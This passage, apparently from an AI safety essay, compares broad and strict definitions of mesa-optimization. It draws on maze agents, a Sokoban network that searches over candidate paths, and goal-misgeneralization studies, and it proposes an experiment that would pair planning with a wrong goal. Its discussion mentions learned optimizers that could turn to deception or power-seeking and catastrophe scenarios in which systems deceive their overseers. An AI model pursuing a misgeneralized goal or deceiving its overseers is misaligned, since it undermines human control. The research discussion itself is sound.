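Langosco and colleagues did not claim that their agents demonstrated mesa-optimization in Hubinger and colleagues' strict sense, and nobody has since found an internal search in any of those agents. But when someone in a later forum discussion cited the experiments as a demonstration of mesa-optimization, one of the paper's authors replied that it depends on the definition, and that an agent that reliably solves mazes can reasonably be considered an optimizer even if it uses no explicit search.

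There is a good case for this broader use. If a mouse ends up in the same corner of a thousand different mazes, the corner explains its behaviour better than any list of moves, and one can establish this without examining the network's internals. The internal definition is also hard to apply. The network that fills dead ends follows a fixed procedure, but the FAR AI researcher called it "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points in a maze. The Sokoban network's search likewise consists of values spreading across a grid, so it is not obvious why the definition should include one network and exclude the other.

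The narrower definition has a different advantage in that it supports predictions about situations nobody has tried. A system that searches for ways to reach an objective may find one that never came up in training, which can be a problem even if the objective is right. Langosco and colleagues mention a system that is meant to predict accurately and does so by making its own predictions come true. They add that mesa-optimization could lead to deception or power-seeking even without distribution shift. If every competent policy counts as an optimizer, the term no longer distinguishes the systems most likely to do these things.

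Taufeeque and colleagues believe their Sokoban network shows conclusively that some agents are mesa-optimizers. They cite its planning process, and they regard the values in its path channels as a learned measure of which moves are worth making. The network develops several candidate paths, which grow, meet obstacles and suppress each other until one is left, and then it acts on that one. This is most of what people usually mean by search, though a strict reader of the definition of a mesa-optimizer might object that the network never scores whole plans and compares them.

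According to Shah and colleagues, the danger arises when an agent's skills carry over to a new situation but its goal does not, whether or not the agent uses search. The 3D agent, for example, probably does not plan, but it loses far more points by skilfully following a bad partner than it would by standing still, and those losses are no less serious if it is only imitating.

I think this is right for the failures seen so far, but search could still affect how bad a failure can get. Shah and colleagues' examples of how goal misgeneralization could lead to catastrophe involve systems that devise new plans and deceive the people overseeing them, which an agent with only a habit of following the nearest partner could not do.

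No published study seems to have found planning and a wrong goal in the same agent. The Sokoban networks plan but push the boxes where their designers want them, and nobody has found a plan in the mice that go to the wrong place. One could try to produce both by training a Sokoban network on levels where the targets are always on the same four squares, then moving the targets. If its path channels still routed the boxes to the old squares, and rerouted them there when a wall blocked the way, the network would be planning for the wrong goal.
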